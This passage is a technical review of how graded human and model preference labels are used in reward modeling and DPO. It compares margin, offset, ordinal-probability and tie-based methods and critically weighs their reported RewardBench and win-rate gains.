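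Three to five people graded most pairs, and they often disagreed. Their agreement on which response was better and by how much was 0.489, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, then removed pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged about zero. This raised agreement to 0.878, but agreement would have risen even if the grades were mostly noise, because the filter selects for it.

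Amini and colleagues add a similar margin, which they call an offset, to DPO. It is the logarithm of the difference between the two responses' quality scores. A difference of one point gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO, and a difference of six points gives 1.79. Classifiers supplied the scores for the tests on sentiment and toxicity, but people supplied them for the third test, on summaries, using a seven-point scale. Whitfill and Slocum overlook this third test when they say that the method takes preference strength from a reward model trained on ordinal feedback.

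Grades can also describe how many people would prefer a response. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The label then becomes a target probability of 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.10. A single "slightly better" label therefore doesn't push the gap toward infinity, but the gap still measures how many people prefer the response rather than how strongly they prefer it.

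Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, add just one extra grade, a tie. In one version of their method, a response wins only if it seems better by more than a threshold α, so it wins with probability σ(gap − α). They set α to log 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time. A recorded tie pulls the gap towards zero.

| Method | Source of the grades | Measured result |
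|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, margin | People | More accurate helpfulness reward model, especially on clearly different pairs |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, margin | People | 91.5 on RewardBench, the same as without grades |
| Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, multiplied loss | People | 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 |
| Amini and colleagues, summaries | People | Won 48% to 62% of comparisons with DPO, depending on sampling temperature |
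| Amini and colleagues, sentiment and toxicity | Classifiers | Usually a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence, especially with little data |
| Liu and colleagues, five grades | Reward model trained on binary labels | RewardBench accuracy rose from 76.7% to 81.0% for one model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for another |
| Chen and colleagues, ties | Translation metric or a DPO model's own gaps | Adding ties no longer made the policy worse, as it did with ordinary DPO |

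The larger gains come from grades that a model supplied. Those grades lack the noise of human grades, and in the sentiment test the classifier that set the offsets also judged the results. With human grades, the improvements are small. Amini and colleagues compared summaries on only 100 prompts, so a 57% win rate could easily be chance. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies with DPO versions of their three losses, the win rates on Arena-Hard were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, with margins of error of about 3 points.

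RewardBench measures only how often a reward model ranks the better response higher, but in one experiment Liu and colleagues also tested the size of the gaps between rewards. They trained reward models on 32,768 pairs with different proportions of ties and measured how well the gaps predicted a larger reward model's preference probabilities. Without ties, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an average loss of 6.48, worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% every time. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.2% to 84.9%, so the ties improved the size of the gaps much more than the ranking of the responses.
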